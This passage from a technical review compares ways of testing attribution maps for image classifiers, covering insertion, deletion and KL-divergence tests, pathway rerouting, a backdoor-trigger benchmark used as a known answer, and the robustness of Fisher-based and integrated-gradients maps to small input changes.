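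Distribution-based tests can be more vulnerable to unfamiliar inputs, depending on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. Suppose a model is almost certain of "dog" and gives "jigsaw puzzle" a probability of one in a million. The holes in the image raise "jigsaw puzzle" to 0.1 and lower "dog" to 0.9. With the original prediction first, the divergence is 0.105. With the new prediction first, it is 1.06, mostly because of "jigsaw puzzle". Putting the original prediction first is therefore safer, but the divergence still includes any confidence the model loses because of the holes.

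### The right output by a different route

A map can also score well on an insertion test by making the network reach the right answer in a new way. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. They demonstrated it with a method that searches for the pixel ranking with the best insertion curve. On ImageNet, the method reached an insertion score of 0.729 with VGG16 and 0.849 with ResNet50, compared with 0.453 and 0.563 for Grad-CAM, but its maps were scattered fragments. When they ran the search on all-black images, it could still produce the requested class for at least 92.8 percent of targets.

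They then checked whether the score depended on the network's usual computation:

1. Run the network on the original image and switch off channels in its last block of features, always choosing the one whose loss most reduces the predicted class's probability, until that probability has halved.
2. Repeat the insertion test with those channels switched off.
3. Divide the new insertion score by the old one. A ratio near 1 means that the map's success barely depends on the channels behind the original prediction.

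The ratio was 0.79 for VGG16 and 0.82 for ResNet50. For Grad-CAM and the other methods in the main comparison, it was between 0.36 and 0.46. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels had almost no effect, so the low ratios come from the choice of channels.

Integrated gradients isn't in that comparison because its insertion scores were too low for a ratio to mean much. It scored 0.098 with VGG16 and 0.154 with ResNet50, the lowest of all the methods. But it had the best deletion score in three of four settings, including both on ImageNet, and the second best in the fourth. The insertion-optimised maps had the worst deletion scores or tied for worst. A method's ranking therefore depends heavily on which test is used. Kim and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.309 for integrated gradients with VGG16 on ImageNet, about three times as high, so absolute scores from different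 studies are not comparable.

A KL-based test would not detect rerouting either, since two different computations can produce the same output distribution. Representation shift might, because it compares the network's internal activations. With VGG16, the squared distance between the last block's activations and their original values averaged 3.62 for the insertion-optimised maps and 0.57 for Grad-CAM++. But cosine similarity, which compares only directions, was 0.34 for the insertion-optimised maps and even lower, at 0.26, for integrated gradients, probably because the few scattered pixels it inserts first don't restore the prediction. A large shift can therefore mean either that the network reached the original prediction through a different computation or that it didn't reach that prediction.

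Zhang and McMillan reduced the rerouting by blocking updates that would move hidden activations away from their original values. The stricter version of this filter succeeded on only 0.1 percent of the black-image targets but still beat Grad-CAM on ImageNet insertion, with scores of 0.512 and 0.590. They acknowledge that their ratio can only rank methods, and that switching off channels can create unnatural states inside the network. On a vision transformer, a similar ratio did not distinguish the insertion-optimised maps (0.453) from those of the established method AttnLRP (0.467).

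*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives another reason to examine more than the map, which it describes as the result of many routes from the output back to the pixels. In its weight-randomisation tests, the change in an image's map correlated only weakly with the change in its routes (at most 0.19).

### Planting a known answer

The backdoor benchmark of Yang and colleagues avoids some of these problems because they planted the trigger that causes the prediction. Each attribution method explains the class that the trigger produces. The test then replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean photograph, which looks far more natural than a black patch. If the method has found the trigger, the model returns to its normal prediction.

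One of the benchmark's measures also requires a method to both lower the planted class and restore the true one, because a method based on adversarial attacks might do only the first. All nine methods were better at lowering the planted class than at restoring the true one. This measure is a small step towards tracking the whole distribution, although it follows only two classes.

AGI did much better here than in the DiffID comparison. AGI and SmoothGrad located important pixels best, but AGI was less stable because it chooses rival classes at random. Methods that integrate gradients gave the most consistent results across the three datasets.

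Integration methods did better when they explained logits, most clearly at locating the trigger, while Grad-CAM-type methods did better when they explained probabilities. The gap between results for the two outputs narrowed as the number of classes grew, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the softmax function. But their datasets also differ in image size and content, so the number of classes may not be the cause. The ranking of methods was similar whether the test measured changes in logits or in probabilities.

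The trigger strongly raises one logit, so a logit map can show it despite any part shared by all the logits. Logits may not be the better choice for ordinary photographs, which have no planted feature to dominate the map.

Object outlines are a weaker substitute for a known answer, because the model may legitimately use the background. In *Playing the Network Backward*, a method tuned for localisation matched object outlines better than AttnLRP (0.711 against 0.644). It did worse than AttnLRP when the test removed pixels (7.48 against 6.43, where lower is better).

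### A comparison on both kinds of test

No published study seems to score both target-free and class-conditioned methods on both class-based and distribution-based tests. Jethani and colleagues come closest, but their curves track the true label, and Liu and colleagues' benchmark tracks only the correct word.

Such a study would need little extra computation, because every run of the model returns all the class probabilities, so the same sequence of removals gives both the predicted class's log-probability and the KL divergence from the original prediction. The study should report confident and uncertain predictions separately, since the two tests nearly coincide for confident ones. It should also rank the features in every signed map by absolute score as well as by signed score, and include random rankings to measure how much the filler alone changes the prediction.

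The choice of methods to compare matters as much as the choice of tests. SHAP-KL and integrated gradients differ in the output they explain, the removal procedure and the use of a surrogate. A cleaner comparison would apply integrated gradients, with the same baseline and straight path, to the predicted class's log-probability, to the entropy and to the sum of the log-probabilities weighted by the original prediction. Any difference between the maps would then come from the output alone.

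A model trained with two backdoor triggers could provide uncertain predictions whose causes are known. One trigger would make the model predict class A and the other class B. Some test images would contain both triggers, adjusted so that the model gives the two classes similar probabilities. A correct map for A should give the first trigger positive scores and the second negative scores, while a correct target-free map should give both high scores. Checking the maps against the triggers' positions would favour neither targeted nor target-free methods.

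If each kind of method did better only on its own kind of test, the choice between them would depend on the user's question. There would be evidence of a real advantage for target-free maps if they also did better on class-based tests of uncertain predictions, even against a map of the class's log-probability.

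## Robustness to small changes in the input

An attribution map is robust if small changes to the input change it only slightly. A map can be unstable because the software switches to a different target when the predicted class changes, or because the model's gradients vary sharply between neighbouring inputs. Explaining the whole prediction avoids the switch of target, but the gradients can still vary sharply.

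Early research on this problem mostly concerned gradients. According to Nielsen and colleagues, several papers from that period, including *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019), altered images so that the attribution map changed but the prediction did not. Later studies traced the problem more to the networks' non-smooth decision boundaries than to the attribution methods. If these studies are right, target-free methods have the same weakness.

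### The jump at a class boundary

In the three-class example, lowering feature 1 from 1.01 to 0.99 while keeping the other features at 1 changes the predicted class from A to B. The last column of the table gives the distance each map moves, divided by its original length.

| Map | Feature 1 at 1.01 | Feature 1 at 0.99 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, logit of the predicted class | (2.02, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | 1.26 |
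| IG, logit A throughout | (2.02, 0, 1) | (1.98, 0, 1) | 0.018 |
| IG on logits, weighted by class probability | (0.956, 0.928, 1) | (0.917, 0.945, 1) | 0.025 |
| Fisher diagonal | (0.997, 0.995, 0) | (0.995, 0.997, 0) | 0.002 |

The predicted-class map changes by more than its own length, while no entry of the Fisher diagonal changes by more than 0.003. But the map for class A is also stable if the user keeps A as the target. At class boundaries, target-free methods are therefore more stable than methods that explain the predicted class, but not more stable than methods that explain a class the user has fixed.

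To see where the jump comes from, let $\phi^{(c)}(x)$ be the map for class $c$ and $S(x) = \sum_c w_c(x)\,\phi^{(c)}(x)$ a weighted sum of these maps. If the input moves by $\delta$, the sum changes by

$$\sum_c w_c(x+\delta)\big[\phi^{(c)}(x+\delta) - \phi^{(c)}(x)\big] + \sum_c \big[w_c(x+\delta) - w_c(x)\big]\phi^{(c)}(x).$$

If the weights and the class maps are continuous, both parts shrink to zero as $\delta$ does. A predicted-class method gives the top class a weight of 1 and the others 0, so when the top class changes from $a$ to $b$, the second part jumps to $\phi^{(b)} - \phi^{(a)}$, however small $\delta$ is. Weighting by class probabilities avoids this jump because they change continuously. The Fisher diagonal also avoids it because it combines the logit derivatives using only the probabilities.

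Continuous maps can still change quickly. If we multiply all the logits in the example by 100, the probability of A falls from 0.88 to 0.12 over the same step. During this step, the Fisher score of feature 1 rises from about 4,200 to 10,000 at the tie, then falls back to 4,200. A model that is confident almost up to the boundary therefore has unstable Fisher scores near the boundary.

A target-free attribution can still jump when the predicted class changes if the method uses that class for something other than the target. The entropy maps of Perez and colleagues, for example, use it to choose a baseline. Methods that integrate along an adversarial attack can have a similar problem, because the attack may reach a different rival class after a small change in the input.

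### Leading eigenvectors can turn abruptly

Fisher Scope and the medical-imaging method of Sengupta and Anastasio use leading eigenvectors instead of the diagonal. If a small change in the input changes a Fisher matrix $F$ by $E$, the leading eigenvector $u_1$ becomes approximately

$$u_1 + \sum_{k>1} \frac{u_k^\top E\, u_1}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_k}\, u_k,$$

where $\lambda_k$ and $u_k$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $F$. The denominator is the gap between the largest eigenvalue and each of the others. When a gap is tiny, even a small $E$ can turn the eigenvector a long way.

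At the tied input (1, 1, 1), the two non-zero eigenvalues are far apart, so the leading eigenvector is stable. Near (−2, −2, 1), where the model gives C a probability of just over 0.96, the eigenvalues are only a few percent apart. Moving feature 1 from −1.95 to −2.05 turns the leading eigenvector from (0.98, −0.18, 0) to (0.17, −0.99, 0), an angle of about 70 degrees. An attribution map based on this eigenvector would rank feature 1 far ahead of feature 2 before the step and far behind it afterwards. Over the same step, the Fisher diagonal goes from (0.076, 0.069, 0) to (0.063, 0.070, 0), so its ranking also changes, but the scores of the two features stay close. The top class is C throughout, so the instability does not come from crossing a class boundary.

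The diagonal is steadier because it includes every eigenvector, weighted by its eigenvalue:

$$F_{ii} = \sum_k \lambda_k u_{k,i}^2.$$

When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, their eigenvectors can rotate into each other with almost no effect on a sum over both. Using several eigenvectors could therefore make Fisher Scope's maps steadier, though it hardly improved their faithfulness in tests by Liu and colleagues. Sengupta and Anastasio keep a number of eigenvectors that varies with the input, so their map can jump when that number changes.

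### Irregular gradients

The gradient of the earlier one-feature function, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, drops from 1 at $x = 0.99$ to 0 at $x = 1.01$. Suppose a two-class model uses $f(x)$ as the logit for the first class and zero as the logit for the second. Between these points, the probability of the first class rises only from 0.729 to 0.731, but the feature's Fisher score drops from 0.198 to zero. The Fisher diagonal can also magnify smaller irregularities because it squares the gradients, so a 10 percent increase in a gradient raises the score by 21 percent.

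Integrated gradients handles this kink well. From a baseline of zero, the score for $f$ goes from 0.99 to 1, because a short flat stretch at the end of the path hardly affects the total. For other functions, the map can still jump. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0), the map is (1.01, 0) at the input (1.01, 1) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1). The straight path stays on one side of the kink for the first input and on the other side for the second, so averaging the gradients along each path doesn't smooth the jump. This function has only one output, so a change of target can't cause the jump.

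Shapley values for the same function move only from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.495, 0.505). They depend on the function's values with features present or missing, not on its gradients. SHAP-KL has the same advantage, since its exact map changes continuously with the input if the surrogate's probabilities do. In practice, SHAP-KL uses random sampling, so two runs on the same input can give different scores.

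*Playing the Network Backward* discusses another approach, in which Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the network by replacing ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of ReLU. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, but the slope of softplus changes at a rate of at most $1/(4\theta)$, where a larger $\theta$ gives a rounder curve. This limits how fast the gradients can change with the input, which would help Fisher scores as much as class maps.

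### Measuring sensitivity

To measure robustness, researchers usually add random noise to an input, recompute the map for each noisy copy and record how far it moves. In *Playing the Network Backward*, each image had 50 copies, with uniform noise of up to 0.2 in either direction on every input value. The distance for copy $k$ is

$$d_k = \frac{\|\psi(a(x+\xi_k)) - \psi(a(x))\|}{\|\psi(a(x))\|},$$

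where $a$ is the attribution map, $\xi_k$ is the noise, and $\psi$ takes absolute values and divides them by the largest. Maximum sensitivity is the largest of the 50 distances, and average sensitivity is their mean. Lower values mean steadier maps.

The table gives results for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, averaged over 200 ImageNet photographs. The last column comes from a deletion test on 565 images. It gives the average logit of the target class while the test removes the top 20 percent of pixels, so lower is better there too.

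| Method | Maximum sensitivity | Average sensitivity | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.290 | 0.922 | 8.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.090 | 0.825 | 7.93 |
| LIME | 0.937 | 0.668 | 7.68 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.897 | 0.650 | 7.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.597 | 0.468 | 7.02 |
| AttnLRP | 0.456 | 0.342 | 6.43 |
| Attention rollout | 0.208 | 0.122 | 8.06 |

In the worst of the 50 copies, the integrated-gradients map typically changed by more than its own norm. SmoothGrad roughly halved this change by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input. Two nearby inputs have mostly overlapping neighbourhoods, so their averages are similar. The same averaging would work on the Fisher diagonal.

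Nielsen and colleagues advised users who need robustness to choose gradient methods over methods that remove features. Here, however, LIME and KernelSHAP, which remove features, were more robust than integrated gradients. Those two methods scored 80 large image regions instead of single pixels, which may explain part of the difference.

Attention rollout, which needs no target, was the most stable method in the table, but it did about as badly as the plain gradient on the deletion test. A method that returned the same map for every input would have a sensitivity of zero, so low sensitivity is weak evidence of a good method unless its maps are also faithful. Sharper maps can also be less stable. The version of LRP in *Playing the Network Backward* had a maximum sensitivity of 0.166 in its standard form, but 0.729 after tuning to match object outlines.

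Maximum sensitivity also depends on whether the target class stays fixed. This test uses the same target class for every noisy copy of an image, so the values mainly reflect irregular gradients. If the software chose the class again for each copy, a single change of class could determine the maximum. If each of 50 copies independently had a 5 percent chance of changing class, 92 percent of images would have at least one change.

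### Changing the weights along the path

Two variants of integrated gradients are intended to make the attribution maps more stable by changing the weight of each gradient. Both explain a single output, so the user of a classifier still has to choose a target class.

Instead of using one baseline, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average over baselines drawn at random from the straight line between the original baseline and the input. A baseline that lies a fraction $s$ of the way along uses only the gradients after $s$. The gradient at $\alpha$ therefore counts only for baselines with $s$ below $\alpha$. If $G(\alpha)$ is the probability of drawing such a baseline, the average is

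$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

This takes one pass along the path, with no random sampling. If all baselines on the line are equally likely, then $G(\alpha) = \alpha$, so gradients near the original baseline get the least weight.

Kamalov and colleagues then treat each gradient as a signal plus random noise that is independent at every point on the path. The variance of a score is proportional to the integral of the squared weights. That integral is 1 for integrated gradients and $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = 1/3$ for the new method, so the variance falls by two thirds.

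But the scores shrink as well. For logit A of the three-class example, the map falls from (2, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0.5). The scores shrink by a factor of 0.5 and the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of 0.577, so the noise is about 15 percent larger relative to the scores. For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, where the output changes only in the first half of the path, the score falls from 1 to 0.25, and the relative noise more than doubles. The method reduces the relative noise only when the output changes mostly near the input. It also does not satisfy ordinary completeness, because the scores sum to the output at the input minus the average output along the path.

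Kamalov and colleagues tested the result on three simple functions of three variables, with artificial noise added to the gradients. The variance fell to between 0.334 and 0.339 of its original value. The test confirms the formula, but it doesn't show that gradients in a real network behave like independent noise, or that the maps change less when the input changes.

The other variant, which Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) propose in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, divides up the change in the output at each step of the path. The share of feature $i$ is

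$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}},$$

where $g_i$ is the feature's gradient and $\tau$ is a temperature. The name refers to the entropy of these shares, not of the model's prediction. The formula gives the most even shares possible for a required level of average squared gradient. A small $\tau$ gives nearly everything to the features with the largest gradients, and a large $\tau$ makes the shares almost equal.

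The shares sum to one at every step, so the scores are complete, but an irrelevant feature also gets a share. For logit A of the three-class example, with the recommended $\tau$ of 3, the map is (1.84, 0.48, 0.68), although feature 2 has no effect on logit A. All the shares are also positive, so a single step can't raise one feature's score and lower another's.

Myana and colleagues prove an upper bound, proportional to $1/\tau$, on the part of a map's change that comes from changing shares. The proof assumes a limit on how fast gradients change, which a ReLU kink violates. Increasing $\tau$ always tightens the bound, but it also makes the shares more equal, and a map with equal shares doesn't show which features matter. They chose $\tau = 3$ by experiment.

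On ImageNet, they report that their method was about 55 times more stable than the next-best one, averaged over six networks and three measures. Most of that advantage comes from measures that don't divide by the length of the map. With ResNet101, for example, their method's maximum sensitivity was 0.000086, against 0.687 for integrated gradients. A total score of 1 spread evenly over 10,000 pixels gives a map with a length of 0.01, so the map can't change much unless the scores become uneven.

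The remaining measure divides the relative change in the map by the relative change in the input. On this measure, the method was between 1.4 and 13 times better than the next best, depending on the network. Even this measure favours evenly spread maps, because the evenly spread part increases the map's norm but hardly changes when the input does. The method's ranking of pixels seems to suffer little. With ResNet101, its insertion score was 0.489, compared with 0.395 for integrated gradients and 0.492 for IDGI, an earlier method that makes each pixel's share proportional to its squared gradient.

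### Training a steadier model

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, change the model rather than the attribution method. They use adversarial training, in which they repeatedly search for a small change to a training image that makes the model do worse, then train the model on the altered image. They also add a block near the start of the network that blurs each channel of the feature map, mixes the blurred channels and adds the result back to the original map.

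Their argument starts from a one-layer model $f(x) = H(w^\top x)$, for which

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sup|H''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x' - x\|.$$

Gradients change less with the input when the function curves less and the weights are smaller. Training can influence both, but the inequality does not directly apply to a deep network.

Bhusal and colleagues compared three versions of a model on FMNIST (pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten classes of ImageNet). When they added noise to the images, adversarial training kept the gradient and integrated-gradients maps more similar to the originals, and the blurring block helped further. But adversarial training worsened relative output stability, which compares the change in a map with the change in the logits (lower is better). The table gives this measure for integrated gradients, followed by the model's accuracy on unaltered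 images.

| Training | FMNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.26 / 89.9% | 4.25 / 90.9% | 5.56 / 96.3% |
| Adversarial | 9.19 / 79.9% | 4.48 / 80.5% | 5.60 / 70.8% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 8.56 / 80.3% | 4.36 / 80.8% | 5.57 / 66.6% |

Blurring recovered only part of the loss, though another table in the same paper gives 4.16 for the blurred CIFAR-10 model, which would be better than ordinary training. The ratio can be higher even if the maps didn't move more, because adversarial training also makes the logits respond less to small changes, which shrinks the denominator.

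The blurred models lose almost 30 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNette. In a survey, 65 graduate students rated the plain-gradient maps from these models as the most informative, with an average of 3.33 out of 5, compared with 2.08 for maps from ordinarily trained models. However, the maps explain only the blurred models, so the approach does not help someone who needs to explain an existing model.

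The experiments explained the logit of the predicted class, and the noise test counted only copies whose prediction stayed the same, so the results leave out the jump at a class boundary. Smoother gradients should also benefit target-free maps, except possibly leading eigenvectors. For example, the training method of Miyato and colleagues lowers the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, which could bring it closer to the second largest. When these two eigenvalues are close, a small change in the input can turn the leading eigenvector a lot.

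### When a map should change

A map should change when the model's behaviour changes. Nielsen and colleagues want maps to stay stable under small changes that don't affect the decision, but to change clearly when an attack alters it. By this standard, the jump in the predicted-class map in the three-class example is correct, since the decision changes from A to B.

Whether that is reasonable depends on how the prediction is used. If software acts only on the top class, the switch from A to B matters, and a map of the whole distribution would hide it. For someone who reads the probabilities, the prediction has barely changed, since the KL divergence between the two predictions is about 0.0002, and a map that suddenly reverses would wrongly suggest that the evidence had changed.

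An attribution map may also need to change while the output stays nearly the same. As the input to $\max(x_1, x_2)$ moves from (1.01, 1) to (0.99, 1), the output only falls from 1.01 to 1, but it now depends on the second feature instead of the first. A robustness test would count the resulting jump in the gradient as a failure, even though the gradient correctly describes how the function responds to small changes at each point.

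A better test would compare the change in a map with the change in what the map explains. Relative output stability nearly does this for class maps. For a map of the whole prediction, the comparison should use the KL divergence between the predictions for the original and changed inputs, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the logits but not the prediction.

### Evidence on target-free maps

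There is little direct evidence on how steady target-free maps are. The sensitivity of 0.208 for attention rollout is a direct measurement, but rollout ignores the output layer, so this result reveals little about methods that explain the predicted distribution. Sengupta and Anastasio saw large changes in their Fisher maps under attacks meant to mislead the classifier, but these changes don't show how the maps behave when the prediction stays the same.

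The removal tests used to evaluate label-free attribution, Fisher Scope and SHAP-KL don't measure how much the attribution maps change when the input changes slightly. The advantage of target-free methods at class boundaries follows from the mathematics, but its size in real networks is unknown.

Researchers could test how switching target classes affects a map's stability by adding the same noise to images near a class boundary and making three maps for each noisy copy: one for the copy's top class, one for the original image's top class, and one for the whole output distribution. All three should use the same attribution method, such as integrated gradients on log-probabilities, and the third should weight the classes by the model's prediction for that copy. The difference in sensitivity between the first two maps would show how much instability comes from switching targets, and the difference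 between the second and third would show whether explaining the whole distribution makes a map steadier than keeping the class fixed. A deletion test on the same images would identify maps that are steady only because they don't depend on the model.
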